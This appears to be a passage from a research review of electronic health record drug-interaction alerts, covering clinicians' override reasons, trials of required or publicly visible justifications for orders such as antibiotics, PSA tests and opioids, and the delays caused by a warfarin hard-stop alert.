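Wright and colleagues collected a year of data, from 2016, on interaction alerts at ten American health organisations. Clinicians overrode 2,825,785 of 3,096,348 alerts (91 per cent) and chose a reason from a list for 71 per cent of those overrides. Each site had its own list, with three to 100 options. The researchers found 177 different reasons in all and sorted them into categories.

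| Category | Example | Times chosen | Share of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | "Will monitor" | 795,990 | 39.6% |
| Not clinically significant | "Inaccurate warning" | 411,782 | 20.5% |
| Benefit outweighs risk | "No good alternative" | 365,734 | 18.2% |
| Patient tolerated previously | "Current therapy" | 117,923 | 5.9% |
| Dose adjusted | "Adjusted dose" | 101,593 | 5.1% |
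| Not related to drug interactions | "Patient is NOT pregnant" | 84,911 | 4.2% |
| Someone else's responsibility | "Defer to pharmacist" | 52,886 | 2.6% |
| Not ordering a drug | "Entering an historical medication" | 51,570 | 2.6% |
| Agreed with the alert | "Order this agent, will stop other drug" | 11,969 | 0.6% |
| Three other categories | "Emergency" | 16,448 | 0.8% |

The top three categories make up 78 per cent of the recorded reasons, or 56 per cent of all overrides, including those without a reason. A single site supplied 66 per cent of the reasons, so these figures mostly describe one organisation. "Will monitor" and similar options were chosen most often, although only five of the ten sites offered them. As in Saudi Arabia, the results depend heavily on which options each site listed.

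Half of the 177 reasons didn't apply to drug interactions, and seven of the ten sites offered at least one of these. Many sites used the same list for every kind of drug alert, so a clinician warned about two interacting drugs could answer that the patient didn't have the stated allergy. Some sites said their software didn't allow separate lists, while others had never set them up.

The 84,911 irrelevant reasons are therefore the easiest errors to see, and there were probably many more. Suppose a quarter of the options on a list are irrelevant. Clinicians who pick at random will choose one of those a quarter of the time, so if 4.2 per cent of all reasons are irrelevant, about 17 per cent are random picks. Clinicians who always click the top item would be harder to detect, since "will monitor" looks sensible under almost any interaction alert. A few of the reasons the researchers classed as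 irrelevant may have been genuine answers, though. For example, "Will cancel the NSAID" would be a good response to a warning about taking a blood thinner with ibuprofen, which is an NSAID (a common type of painkiller).

Wright and colleagues suggest that a shorter list might make careful answers more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that clinicians will answer. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, clinicians gave one for between 8 and 82 per cent of overrides. The sites with the lowest and highest rates both offered three options, while the site with 100 options got reasons for 12 per cent of overrides.

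### Override rates where the reason was compulsory

Two of the ten sites required a reason for every overridden interaction alert. Adding up the site totals gives the following override rates:

| Reason field | Sites | Alerts | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | 2 | 1,641,702 | 1,521,944 | 92.7% |
| Optional | 8 | 1,454,646 | 1,303,841 | 89.6% |

The override rate was 3.1 percentage points higher at the two sites that required reasons, although it might be expected to be lower if the requirement made clinicians think twice. This comparison does not establish whether the requirement increased overrides, reduced them or had no effect.

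Besides the reason field, the sites differed in their record software and their patients, and one was a children's hospital. A site that displays many weak alerts will have a high override rate whether or not it requires a reason. A high override rate could also have led a hospital to introduce the requirement.

The compulsory group's average also mostly reflects one site, because the larger site displayed 87 per cent of the group's alerts. Override rates at the optional sites ranged from 65 to 95 per cent, and two had higher rates than either compulsory site. With so much variation, a three-point gap between the groups could easily arise even if the reason field had no effect.

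At the larger compulsory site, clinicians overrode 93.1 per cent of alerts. The rate for the same alerts could not have exceeded 100 per cent without the requirement, so requiring a reason lowered it by at most 6.9 percentage points. An effect within that limit could still be valuable. If clinicians would have heeded 3.5 per cent of alerts without the requirement, raising this to 6.9 per cent would have roughly doubled the number they heeded. To measure such an effect, a hospital must change the requirement while keeping the alerts the same, as trials of required justification have tried to do.

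### Promises to monitor the patient

Many override reasons are promises about what the clinician will do next. In the American data, 40 per cent of recorded reasons concerned monitoring or precautions. In Medina, doctors promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose in 60 per cent of overrides. Alanazi and colleagues conclude that the doctors were ready to deal with the consequences of most interactions, but their study shows only that the doctors said they would take these steps.

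Keeping such a promise usually takes a separate step. Suppose a patient on warfarin needs an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The alert warns of bleeding, and the doctor selects "will monitor". After finishing the prescription, she still has to order a blood test to check how quickly the patient's blood clots, and she may forget if she is busy. Only one of the ten American sites had built precautions that clinicians could act on directly, and only for a few interactions. At the other sites, as Wright and colleagues point out, selecting the reason only recorded the clinician's intention.

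In the Boston primary care practices, the records showed monitoring in only about a third of the cases where prescribers had promised it. Some of the other patients may have had unrecorded monitoring or a blood test elsewhere. Those prescribers weren't typical, so the same share may not apply to the 795,990 reasons in the ten-site dataset. Even so, a hospital that counts "will monitor" as evidence of monitoring is likely to overestimate how much takes place.

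The menu's design can also make promises seem more common than they otherwise would. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and 661 of those overrides (89 per cent) came with a promise, most often to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. But every option on the override menu except "other" was a promise. Clinicians typed comments to raise other problems, such as a patient who couldn't tolerate the recommended drug or another doctor who was responsible for the treatment.

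That alert also had a "remind me next visit" option, which clinicians chose 182 times. For a doctor who intends to deal with the problem later, a reminder seems more useful than a recorded promise, because she doesn't have to remember the problem.

Wright and colleagues propose letting clinicians order the precaution from the alert. In the warfarin example, the doctor could order the blood test with the same click that now records that she intends to monitor the patient. The hospital could then check the order log to see whether clinicians were ordering the tests, although somebody would still have to act on the results.

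The same approach would help clinicians who agree with an alert but have to override it. Some of the American systems let them cancel the new drug but not the one the patient was already taking. A doctor who wanted to stop the older drug had to override the alert, record that plan, and then remember to carry it out.

### Records and messages to colleagues

The log already shows that the alert appeared and that the doctor dismissed it, so a reason field adds only her stated reason to the patient's record. An entry such as "benefit outweighs risk" could help show that she considered the danger, which Wright and colleagues say may matter if the patient comes to harm or alleges malpractice. But the entry is weak evidence if she and her colleagues choose the same option for nearly every alert. A promise to monitor the patient could even count against her if she never ordered the monitoring test.

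Reasons are also an unreliable way to inform colleagues. In hospital, a clear explanation can save the pharmacist from phoning the doctor to confirm an order. But Wright and colleagues note that other clinicians often cannot see the reasons, and that pharmacies outside the hospital rarely receive them.

The most worrying reasons pass responsibility to somebody else. Clinicians chose one of these 52,886 times. Some were probably harmless, as when a doctor entered an order that the transplant team had specified. In other cases, clinicians selected "defer to pharmacist" or "defer to primary physician" for their own orders, and the software did not necessarily notify the person they named. The doctor may then assume that the pharmacist is checking the combination when the pharmacist doesn't know about the request. Wright and colleagues recommend making the doctor select a specific person, who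 would then have to review and approve the order.

Better menus can at least make reasons clearer to pharmacists. In *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested a redesign with 20 prescribers in a simulated prescribing system. Each prescriber used both versions, and the researchers balanced the order across the group. The original had a box for typing a reason, while the redesign had a menu of reasons. The redesign also changed when the request for a reason appeared and how prescribers reached it.

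The number of clinically appropriate reasons rose by a median of three per prescriber, and prescribers rated the new version as more efficient. But on first use, five prescribers had trouble finding the new menu, and three thought they couldn't override the alert at all, so the confusing screen in effect turned a soft stop into a hard stop for them.

The better reasons are encouraging, but they don't show that prescribers thought more carefully, because a menu of sensible reasons makes it hard to enter nonsense. A prescriber who would have typed "CCCC" can click "benefit outweighs risk" with just as little thought, and the pharmacist will find the menu entry more convincing. A better test of communication would count how often pharmacists still had to phone the prescriber and how often they caught a dangerous order.

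### Comments that exposed broken alerts

Reasons are more useful for finding bad alerts than for explaining individual decisions. A high override rate shows that clinicians dismiss an alert, but not why. If they mostly answer "inaccurate warning", the hospital should check the rule behind the alert. If they mostly answer "no good alternative", the rule may be correct and prescribers may have no better drug to offer.

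Comparing override reasons across alerts can be useful even if many individual answers are careless. Suppose clinicians choose "inaccurate warning" for 20 per cent of overrides across all interaction alerts, but for 60 per cent of overrides of one particular alert. If the menu is the same for every alert, random clicking is unlikely to explain the difference. Wright and colleagues couldn't make such comparisons because the sites didn't supply drug names, but a hospital can make them with its own log.

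Typed comments can be more specific. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied them as a way to detect malfunctioning alerts. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* traces the idea to a chance discovery at Partners HealthCare in Boston. The researchers had collected 68 cases of malfunctioning alerts from American healthcare institutions. Most often, somebody had reported the problem through a normal channel such as the help desk, but a student found five of the malfunctions, all at Partners, while reading override comments.

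Five out of 68 is a small share, but the student wasn't looking for malfunctions, so a deliberate search might well find more. Wright and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind *Cranky comments*, describe typed reasons for non-medication alerts at one site as "highly informative". They left typed reasons out of their ten-site study partly because these often contain private patient information and sometimes passwords.

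Some malfunctions are easy to recognise once a person describes them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports an alert meant for patients entering hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Another asked doctors to verify a patient's home medications, but appeared if they opened the form before the pharmacist had finished her part. A doctor who keeps seeing either alert could explain the problem in one sentence, but a menu of medical reasons would probably have no option for it.

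The least-effort account may explain why some clinicians write complaints like these while doctors in Riyadh typed nonsense. Typing "CCCC" is a quick way past a box, so a clinician who takes the extra time to write a complaint probably has something to report. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which prescribers facing a compulsory text box often entered a space or random characters. An optional comment box should therefore produce fewer entries than a compulsory one, with a larger share worth reading.

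Reading the typed entries need not take long. Doctors at the Riyadh hospitals, which displayed more than 140,000 alerts a month, typed 13,461 entries in 31 months, or about 434 a month. One person could probably skim a month's entries in an hour or two and discard the nonsense, leaving about 140 to read properly.

In the United States, ONC (2024) set a certification criterion for decision support that included a provision on collecting users' feedback. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, the criterion applies to support that the software actively presents to users, including interruptive alerts.

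ONC's October 2026 deregulatory rule cuts back that criterion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to show clinicians how a predictive tool was trained or meet the existing requirements for managing its risks. Those cuts don't concern feedback on alerts, but the rule may still change the feedback provision. Most of the new rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from the congressional audit office (GAO), so the 2024 requirements still apply in early December.

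Certification can ensure that the software is able to collect comments, but hospitals still have to use them. Wright and colleagues recommend that the team in charge of alerts read the feedback regularly and reply promptly to the clinicians who send it.

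## Does having to justify an order change the decision?

Clinicians drop some needless orders when the EHR prompts them to write a justification that colleagues can read. In two large randomised trials, these prompts reduced antibiotic prescriptions for viral infections and unnecessary tests in older patients. But the comparison groups saw no alert, so the warning that came with the request may account for much of the reduction. In two other trials, both groups saw an alert but only one group had to give a reason, and the researchers found no clear difference between them.

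### A compulsory reason for combining warfarin with painkillers

Taking warfarin with an NSAID painkiller raises the risk of serious bleeding. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) randomised 1,963 clinicians to see either a commercial passive alert about the combination or a customised one that they had to answer. The trial's registry entry, Veeva's *warfarin and non steroidal anti inflammatory drugs nsaid customized alert*, describes the clinicians as resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The researchers expected that having to pause and enter a "reason for override" would make clinicians less likely to prescribe the two drugs together.

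Requiring a reason made no detectable difference. Over 16 months, clinicians gave up the drug that triggered the warning after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25 per cent) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28 per cent). The adjusted odds ratio for ordering the combination was 1.22, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.16, where 1 would mean no difference. Clinicians went ahead after 72.5 per cent of the passive alerts, so the interval corresponds to a rate between 65 and 85 per cent with the customised alert. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but the compulsory reason could still have prevented a few of these orders.

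Fatigue with this particular warning is unlikely to explain the result, because the 1,024 alerts averaged about one for every two clinicians. The least-effort account fits better, because entering a reason is still easier than choosing another painkiller. It is also a small obstacle compared with the hard stop that the same team tried in a separate trial. Some of the overrides may also have been good decisions, since Strom and colleagues counted every reorder as a failure, even if the patient had a sound reason to take both drugs.

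### A justification that colleagues can read

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other viral infections, which antibiotics can't cure. Many already know the guidelines, which may be why training and feedback have had only modest effects. A team that included Stephen Persell and Daniella Meeker tried accountable justification instead.

When a doctor prescribes an antibiotic for a respiratory infection, an alert summarises the guideline, prompts her to justify the prescription and warns her that colleagues will be able to read her justification. If she doesn't enter one, the software records that she left it blank, but it records nothing if she cancels the antibiotic.

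The team's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, explains that a request for a justification signals that guidelines advise against the antibiotic. A doctor might therefore change her mind on medical grounds. She might also keep her medical opinion but skip the antibiotic because she doesn't want colleagues to see her ignoring a guideline.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) piloted the prompt with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic, half of whom were randomly assigned to receive it. The pilot also tested an alert that suggested other treatments and a monthly email that compared each clinician with the clinic's best performers. Some clinicians had all three and some had none. The table shows how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for diagnoses that don't warrant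 them.

| Clinicians | Year before the trial | Trial year |
|---|---|---|
| With the justification prompt | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| In the trial without the prompt | 29.4% | 5.9% |
| Not in the trial | 35.3% | 28.6% |

Prescribing fell steeply with or without the prompt, and the odds ratio for the prompt was 0.98, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. Everyone in the trial had completed some training, received up to $300 a month and knew that researchers were watching. Being watched may have changed their prescribing, although the ten doctors who did not take part may also have been less willing to change. Whatever the cause, clinicians without the prompt prescribed needless antibiotics at only 5.9 per cent of visits, so even a perfect prompt could have lowered the rate by no more than six percentage points.

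Meeker and colleagues (2016) then ran the full trial, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent at practices with the justification prompt. It also fell by 11 points at the control practices, where clinicians had only the training. The difference-in-differences is 7 points (18 − 11), so about three-fifths of the improvement would probably have happened without the prompt. Preventing seven inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions per 100 visits is still worthwhile, since the prompt adds only one box to the screen.

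CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that the monthly emails also beat the control practices, while the alert that suggested other treatments did not beat them significantly. The alert's result is some evidence that a pop-up on the order screen isn't enough by itself. But the alert also differed from the justification prompt in its medical content, because it didn't warn that the antibiotic went against guidelines. The emails' success suggests that doctors' concern for how they compare with others can change their prescribing even when nothing interrupts them.

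### Three alerts for older patients

The next trial, known as BEAGLE, used similar prompts to discourage tests and treatments that often do older people more harm than good. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 primary care practices around Chicago, with 371 clinicians, for 18 months from September 2020. All the clinicians received a short online course. Half the practices also got alerts about three kinds of care:

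- Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or older.
- Urine tests in women aged 65 or older with no recorded symptom or other reason for one.
- Diabetes treatment that pushes blood sugar too low in patients aged 75 or older.

Each alert described the possible harms. The PSA alert also told doctors that most of their colleagues rarely or never ordered the test for men over 75. Doctors who went ahead with a PSA or urine test saw the same kind of justification box as in the antibiotic trials, but the diabetes alert had no such box.

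| Type of care | Justification box | Alert practices, before and after | Comparison practices, before and after | Adjusted difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | Yes | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Unspecified urine tests | Yes | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| Diabetes overtreatment | No | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 (−2.8 to −0.03) |

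All figures are annual rates per 100 eligible patients. The two alerts with a box had the larger effects, even relative to how common each problem was. As a share of the starting rate at the alert practices, the reductions were 27 per cent for PSA tests, 16 per cent for urine tests and 7 per cent for diabetes overtreatment.

The diabetes alert might have had a smaller effect than the others even with a justification box, because the researchers did not randomise which alerts had one and the treatment differs from the tests in other ways. A doctor can skip a PSA test by doing nothing, but to relax a patient's diabetes treatment she has to change a drug that the patient may have taken for years, explain why, and arrange to check the result. The diabetes measure was also slower to show a change. Patients counted as overtreated if they were taking certain diabetes drugs and their latest result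 on a long-term blood sugar test was below 7 per cent. If a doctor lowered a patient's insulin dose, the patient still counted as overtreated until a new test showed 7 per cent or higher.

The other two estimates also need careful interpretation. In the researchers' model, PSA testing fell by only 0.4 per 100 men at the alert practices and rose by 8.2 at the comparison practices. The alerts seem mainly to have prevented an increase, perhaps caused by routine care resuming after the first months of the pandemic. For urine tests, the two groups ended at almost the same rate, and the estimated benefit reflects the higher starting rate at the alert practices. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average, so some of the drop at those practices might have happened without the alerts.

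Discouraging care can also lead to too little of it. Emergency visits for urinary infections did not increase at the alert practices, but slightly more of their patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled later had a test result above 9 per cent. The adjusted difference was 0.47 per 100 patients, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.20.

### PSA reminders that asked for no reason

Doctors also order fewer PSA tests in response to an alert that doesn't ask them to justify the order. In June 2012 the Veterans Affairs health system in Greater Los Angeles introduced a reminder that appeared when a doctor ordered a screening PSA test for a man aged 75 or older. It cited the official recommendation against screening at that age and let the doctor continue or cancel without giving a reason.

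The health system switched the reminder on and off twice. The share of eligible men screened each month fell from 6.7 to 2.7 per cent while the reminder was first on, then rose to 5.0 per cent after it was switched off. The rate fell to 3.5 per cent when the reminder returned, then rose to 6.6 per cent after it was switched off again. A national expert panel had advised against PSA screening for men of all ages ten days before the reminder first appeared, which may explain part of the first fall but can't explain why screening rose each time the reminder was switched off.

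A larger health system in northern California activated a similar alert in October 2015 for men aged 70 or older, with no training or announcement. Doctors needed one extra click to get past it. PSA tests fell from 36.0 to 14.9 per 100 men per year. Testing had already been declining, but it dropped abruptly when the alert appeared.

These results show that a large fall in PSA testing is possible without a justification box. They can't show that a plain alert works as well as one with the box, because neither health system had a comparison group and their rates aren't directly comparable with BEAGLE's. Persell and colleagues also cite a trial by Ho and colleagues that found no significant reduction in unnecessary care from plain alerts. Those alerts stated five recommendations, including the one on PSA screening, without describing harms or requesting a justification.

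### Adding only the box

To measure the effect of requiring a justification, researchers have to give both groups the same warning. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) did this in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, a trial at 48 primary care practices in Pennsylvania and Utah. The trial covered 22,616 patients with new back, joint or muscle pain or a headache who had not received an opioid in the previous year.

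When a clinician at any of the practices prescribed an opioid for such a patient, an alert showed a short checklist of safer-prescribing advice. At half the practices, the clinician also had to type a justification and was told that it would be visible in the record. Half the practices with this requirement, and half of those without it, were also due to receive monthly emails comparing their clinicians with others.

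| Practices | Patients prescribed an opioid |
|---|---|
| Alert only | 4.2% |
| Alert and justification | 3.6% |
| Alert and emails | 2.6% |
| Alert, justification and emails | 1.9% |

Prescribing was lower with the justification box, both with and without the emails. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.74 (interval 0.46 to 1.18). At the 4.2 per cent rate, this estimate means about one fewer opioid prescription per 100 patients than with the alert alone, but the interval runs from about two fewer to slightly more. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of around 20 per cent. The actual rate across all four groups was 3.1 per cent, so the trial had much less chance of detecting a useful effect.

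The emails may not have caused the better result in the practices assigned to them. The odds ratio there was 0.60, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.96, but it was already 0.60 in the months before anyone received an email. Unless clinicians prescribed less because they expected to be compared, those practices probably prescribed fewer opioids to begin with. Kraemer and colleagues couldn't obtain accurate prescribing data from before the trial, so they couldn't correct for such differences, which may also have distorted the estimate for the justification box.

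By the time the alert appeared, it had little influence. Across the four groups, clinicians went ahead with the order after 394 of 447 recorded alerts (88 per cent). They opened the attached list of non-opioid treatments only 13 times.

The trials look less contradictory when arranged by what the comparison group saw:

| Trial | Clinicians with the prompt saw | Comparison clinicians saw | Effect of the prompt |
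|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | Alert with a required reason | Passive alert | None detected |
| Kraemer and colleagues | Alert with a visible justification | The same alert | Lower, but not significantly |
| Persell and colleagues, pilot | Alert with a visible justification | No justification alert | None detected, with little room for one |
| Meeker and colleagues | Alert with a visible justification | No alert | 7.0 points lower |
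| Persell and colleagues, BEAGLE | Alerts on harms and norms, with a visible justification for tests | No alert | 8.7 and 5.5 points lower for tests |

Both clear successes tested the justification box and the warning together. Their results would look much the same whether the warning caused most of the effect or worked only because the box came with it. Kraemer's trial was the only one to change just the box, and its estimate is too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

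### How these prompts differ from an ordinary reason field

At the ten American sites that Wright and colleagues studied, other clinicians often couldn't see the override reasons. Accountable justification makes the reason visible to the next doctor. A doctor can still type "CCCC" instead of a reason, as some did in Riyadh, but a colleague may see that she wrote it.

The software also records a blank answer, so skipping the question has a consequence. Leaving an optional field empty usually takes the least effort and has no consequences. Doctors in the antibiotic and BEAGLE trials could also leave the box empty, so the prompt added little unavoidable work. If only effort mattered, they would skip the box and continue with the order. The pressure must come mainly from the sentence that a blank adds to the record, or from the warning itself.

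Kraemer's trial did not state in the record that a clinician had given no justification, because the committees that oversee the hospitals' software asked the researchers to leave this out. The omission may have weakened the prompt, although the trial was too imprecise to tell. The request also suggests that some hospitals will find the most distinctive part of accountable justification hard to accept.

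Doctors can avoid the justification box by cancelling the order. For a PSA test in an 80-year-old with no symptoms, cancelling takes less work than explaining, and the doctor doesn't have to replace the test with anything. Overriding is usually the least-effort response, but here accountable justification makes cancelling easier. Cancelling is harder when a patient with a cold has come expecting antibiotics, because the doctor has to explain why she isn't prescribing any, or when the patient still needs something for the pain, as in Strom's trial. The least-effort account predicts that a justification box will have more effect when the alternative to the order is to do nothing. The trials fit that prediction, but they differ in too many other ways to test it properly.

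These prompts were also rare. In the last year of BEAGLE, 1,373 men at the alert practices had a PSA test and 1,032 women had a urine test without a recorded reason. That is about 13 patients for each of the 184 clinicians at those practices, or roughly one a month, not counting orders the clinicians cancelled. A doctor can reasonably write one careful sentence a month, but not the three per drug that the Riyadh alerts would have required.

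Rarity can't be enough by itself, however. Strom's customised alert was rarer still, and it had no detectable effect.

A newer trial keeps the prompts rare by showing them only for patients at elevated risk of an overdose. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, its 2026 protocol, lists three triggers: a first opioid prescription in a year, a high dose, and an opioid combined with a benzodiazepine, a class of sedatives that includes diazepam. The woman with the broken wrist who already took diazepam would meet the third trigger, but her doctor would see the prompt only if the software also rated her high-risk.

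### Did care change, or only the record?

A doctor who doesn't want to justify an antibiotic for a cold can instead record the illness as pneumonia. The antibiotic then looks appropriate, and the visit no longer counts as a failure. If doctors did this, the prescribing rate for colds would fall even though patients received just as many antibiotics.

The Chicago pilot provides some evidence that clinicians weren't changing diagnoses in this way. If they had been, the share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis that didn't warrant antibiotics should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 26.0 to 28.7 per cent. Antibiotic prescribing also fell across all respiratory diagnoses combined, from 38.7 to 24.2 per cent, which relabelling can't explain.

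But those figures combine clinicians with and without the justification prompt, and the prompt would be the motive for relabelling. For coughs, pneumonia and other diagnoses outside the main measure, clinicians with the prompt had 29 per cent higher odds of prescribing an antibiotic. Relabelling would raise the odds in this way, but so could chance, since the interval runs from 8 per cent lower to 80 per cent higher. The pilot therefore doesn't rule out that the prompt led to some relabelling, there or in Meeker's larger trial.

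BEAGLE's urine measure is more vulnerable. It counted the share of tested women who had no recorded reason for the test, and a doctor can lower that share without cancelling anything. Suppose that 100 women have a urine test and 30 have no recorded reason:

- Doctors cancel 8 of the 30 tests. That leaves 22 of 92 without a reason, or 24 per cent.
- Doctors order all 100 tests but record a symptom for 6 more women. That leaves 24 of 100 without a reason, also 24 per cent.

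Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have improved documentation more than they reduced testing, so they also looked at all older women who visited the practices, whether or not they had a test. The number who had a urinalysis, the basic form of urine test, fell by 1.0 per 100 women relative to the comparison practices, with an interval from 0.2 to 2.0. The alerts therefore do seem to have prevented some tests. However, antibiotic prescriptions did not fall significantly, and the main reason for discouraging these tests is that they lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

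Better documentation would still have some value, though it wouldn't reduce unnecessary care. If a woman has painful urination and her doctor used to leave it out of the record, noting it helps the next clinician who sees her.

The same problem arises when order forms ask what a drug is for. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes two studies that tracked prescribing over time after hospitals tried to reduce inappropriate use of certain drugs. Orders listing an inappropriate purpose became less common, but overall use of the drugs didn't change. This would happen if prescribers learned which purposes the hospital accepted and went on prescribing as before. A third study reported lower use, but it only compared the periods before and after the change.

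The PSA result is harder to attribute to a change in what doctors recorded. BEAGLE counted every PSA test in men of the right age who had no history of prostate cancer and weren't taking certain hormones, whatever reason the doctor gave, so recording a symptom would not have removed a man from the count. But the measure also included some men who had a good reason for the test, so part of the reduction may have been in useful testing. Biopsies and new cancer diagnoses did not change significantly, but 18 months is too short to show whether fewer tests helped or harmed these men.

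### After the prompts stopped

If the prompts had taught clinicians something or given them a new habit, the benefits should have continued after the prompts ended. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices in Meeker's trial for a year after the prompts and emails stopped. CIDRAP reports the rates of inappropriate antibiotic prescribing at the start and end of that year. The last column shows the control rate minus each group's rate.

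| Practices | Start of the year | End of the year | Gap from control, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 → 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 → 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison emails | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 → 5.5 points |

The justification practices lost about four-fifths of their advantage over the controls, because their prescribing rate rose by 4.1 percentage points while the controls' fell by a further 2.4. Only the practices that had received emails still prescribed significantly less than the controls. The justification practices stayed below their original rate of 23.2 per cent, but the controls had improved so much by then that the lasting improvement can't be credited to the prompt.

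Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails had never been part of the order screen. They also suggest that the emails led clinicians to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor. Both ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test either.

Lucia Petito and colleagues (2025) did the same for BEAGLE. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that PSA testing rose over the following year at the practices that had lost the alerts, but not at the comparison practices. The small difference in diabetes overtreatment disappeared. "The effect dissipates quickly over time," Persell said of the PSA alerts in Feinberg School of Medicine's *Reducing Unnecessary Care With Electronic Alerts*. The same rebound occurred twice with the Los Angeles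 reminder, which had no justification box. Doctors seem to have responded to what was on the screen when they placed the order, whether or not it included a justification box.

The reduction in unspecified urine tests lasted. Doctors may have stopped ordering tests they had come to see as pointless. But they may also have picked up the habit of recording a symptom with every test order, which would keep the measured rate low even if they tested as many women as before.

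Petito and colleagues advise hospitals to leave such alerts in place, or to show them less often to limit alert fatigue. None of these trials tested showing them less often. A trial could show the alert for a random third of orders to test whether doctors keep ordering as if it might appear, or return to their old habits whenever it doesn't.

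## What happens when an alert is hard to override?

A hard stop usually changes more orders than a softer alert because the clinician has to phone somebody or give up the order. But some of the abandoned orders are correct. In the best-known trial of a hard stop, clinicians complied about four times as often as the comparison group, but an ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had not received necessary drugs on time.

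### A block on warfarin with an antibiotic

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing it. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, who also ran the warfarin and painkiller trial, therefore tried a stronger alert. In *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2010), they randomised 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to either a hard stop or the usual phone calls.

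According to the message quoted by Strom and Schinnar (2011) in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, combining warfarin with the antibiotic was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering the antibiotic could phone the pharmacy for an exception. Those ordering warfarin were supposed to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could also bypass the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. The message didn't mention this option, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

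| | Hard stop | Usual phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose orders met the alert's rule | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148, not displayed |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The reorder rate was about half as high with the hard stop, at 42.8 per cent against 86.5 per cent. The adjusted odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (interval 0.045 to 0.33). Compliance was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but was still above the comparison group's at the end.

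Clinicians in the trial's comparison group saw no warning and relied on the pharmacists' calls, so the trial doesn't show how much better a hard stop works than a soft one. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* incorrectly describes this group as seeing a warning that was easy to dismiss.

The ten-minute window also favours the hard stop. If a pharmacist phoned half an hour after an order and the doctor cancelled it, the trial would still have counted a failure. But the trial may also have counted some good responses as failures, such as when a doctor stopped the antibiotic, as the message advised, and then reordered warfarin, the drug that triggered the alert, within ten minutes. This could matter because 78 of the 83 reorders in the hard-stop group were for warfarin, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

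### Four delayed treatments

The ethics board had at first questioned whether it was fair to deny the hard stop to the comparison group. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. They found four problems in the hard-stop group:

- One patient got the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
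- Two patients got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The board still stopped the trial in February 2007, about three weeks before its planned end.

The hard stop probably or definitely caused delays for four of 52 patients, or about one in 13, which is a high rate for a safety feature. There is no comparison figure because the researchers were looking for delays caused by the hard stop.

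Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Reuters Health that the clinicians had probably been distracted and never phoned the pharmacy, according to HCPLive. The least-effort account predicts this kind of mistake because abandoning an order takes less work than making the call, whether or not the patient needs the drug.

### Errors prevented and correct orders delayed

By the trial's measure, a clinician who gave up a dangerous order and one who forgot to phone about a necessary order both complied. The compliance rate therefore adds the hard stop's successes to its failures. To judge whether it did good, a hospital has to subtract one from the other:

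Net benefit = (errors prevented × average harm of an error) − (correct orders delayed × average harm of a delay)

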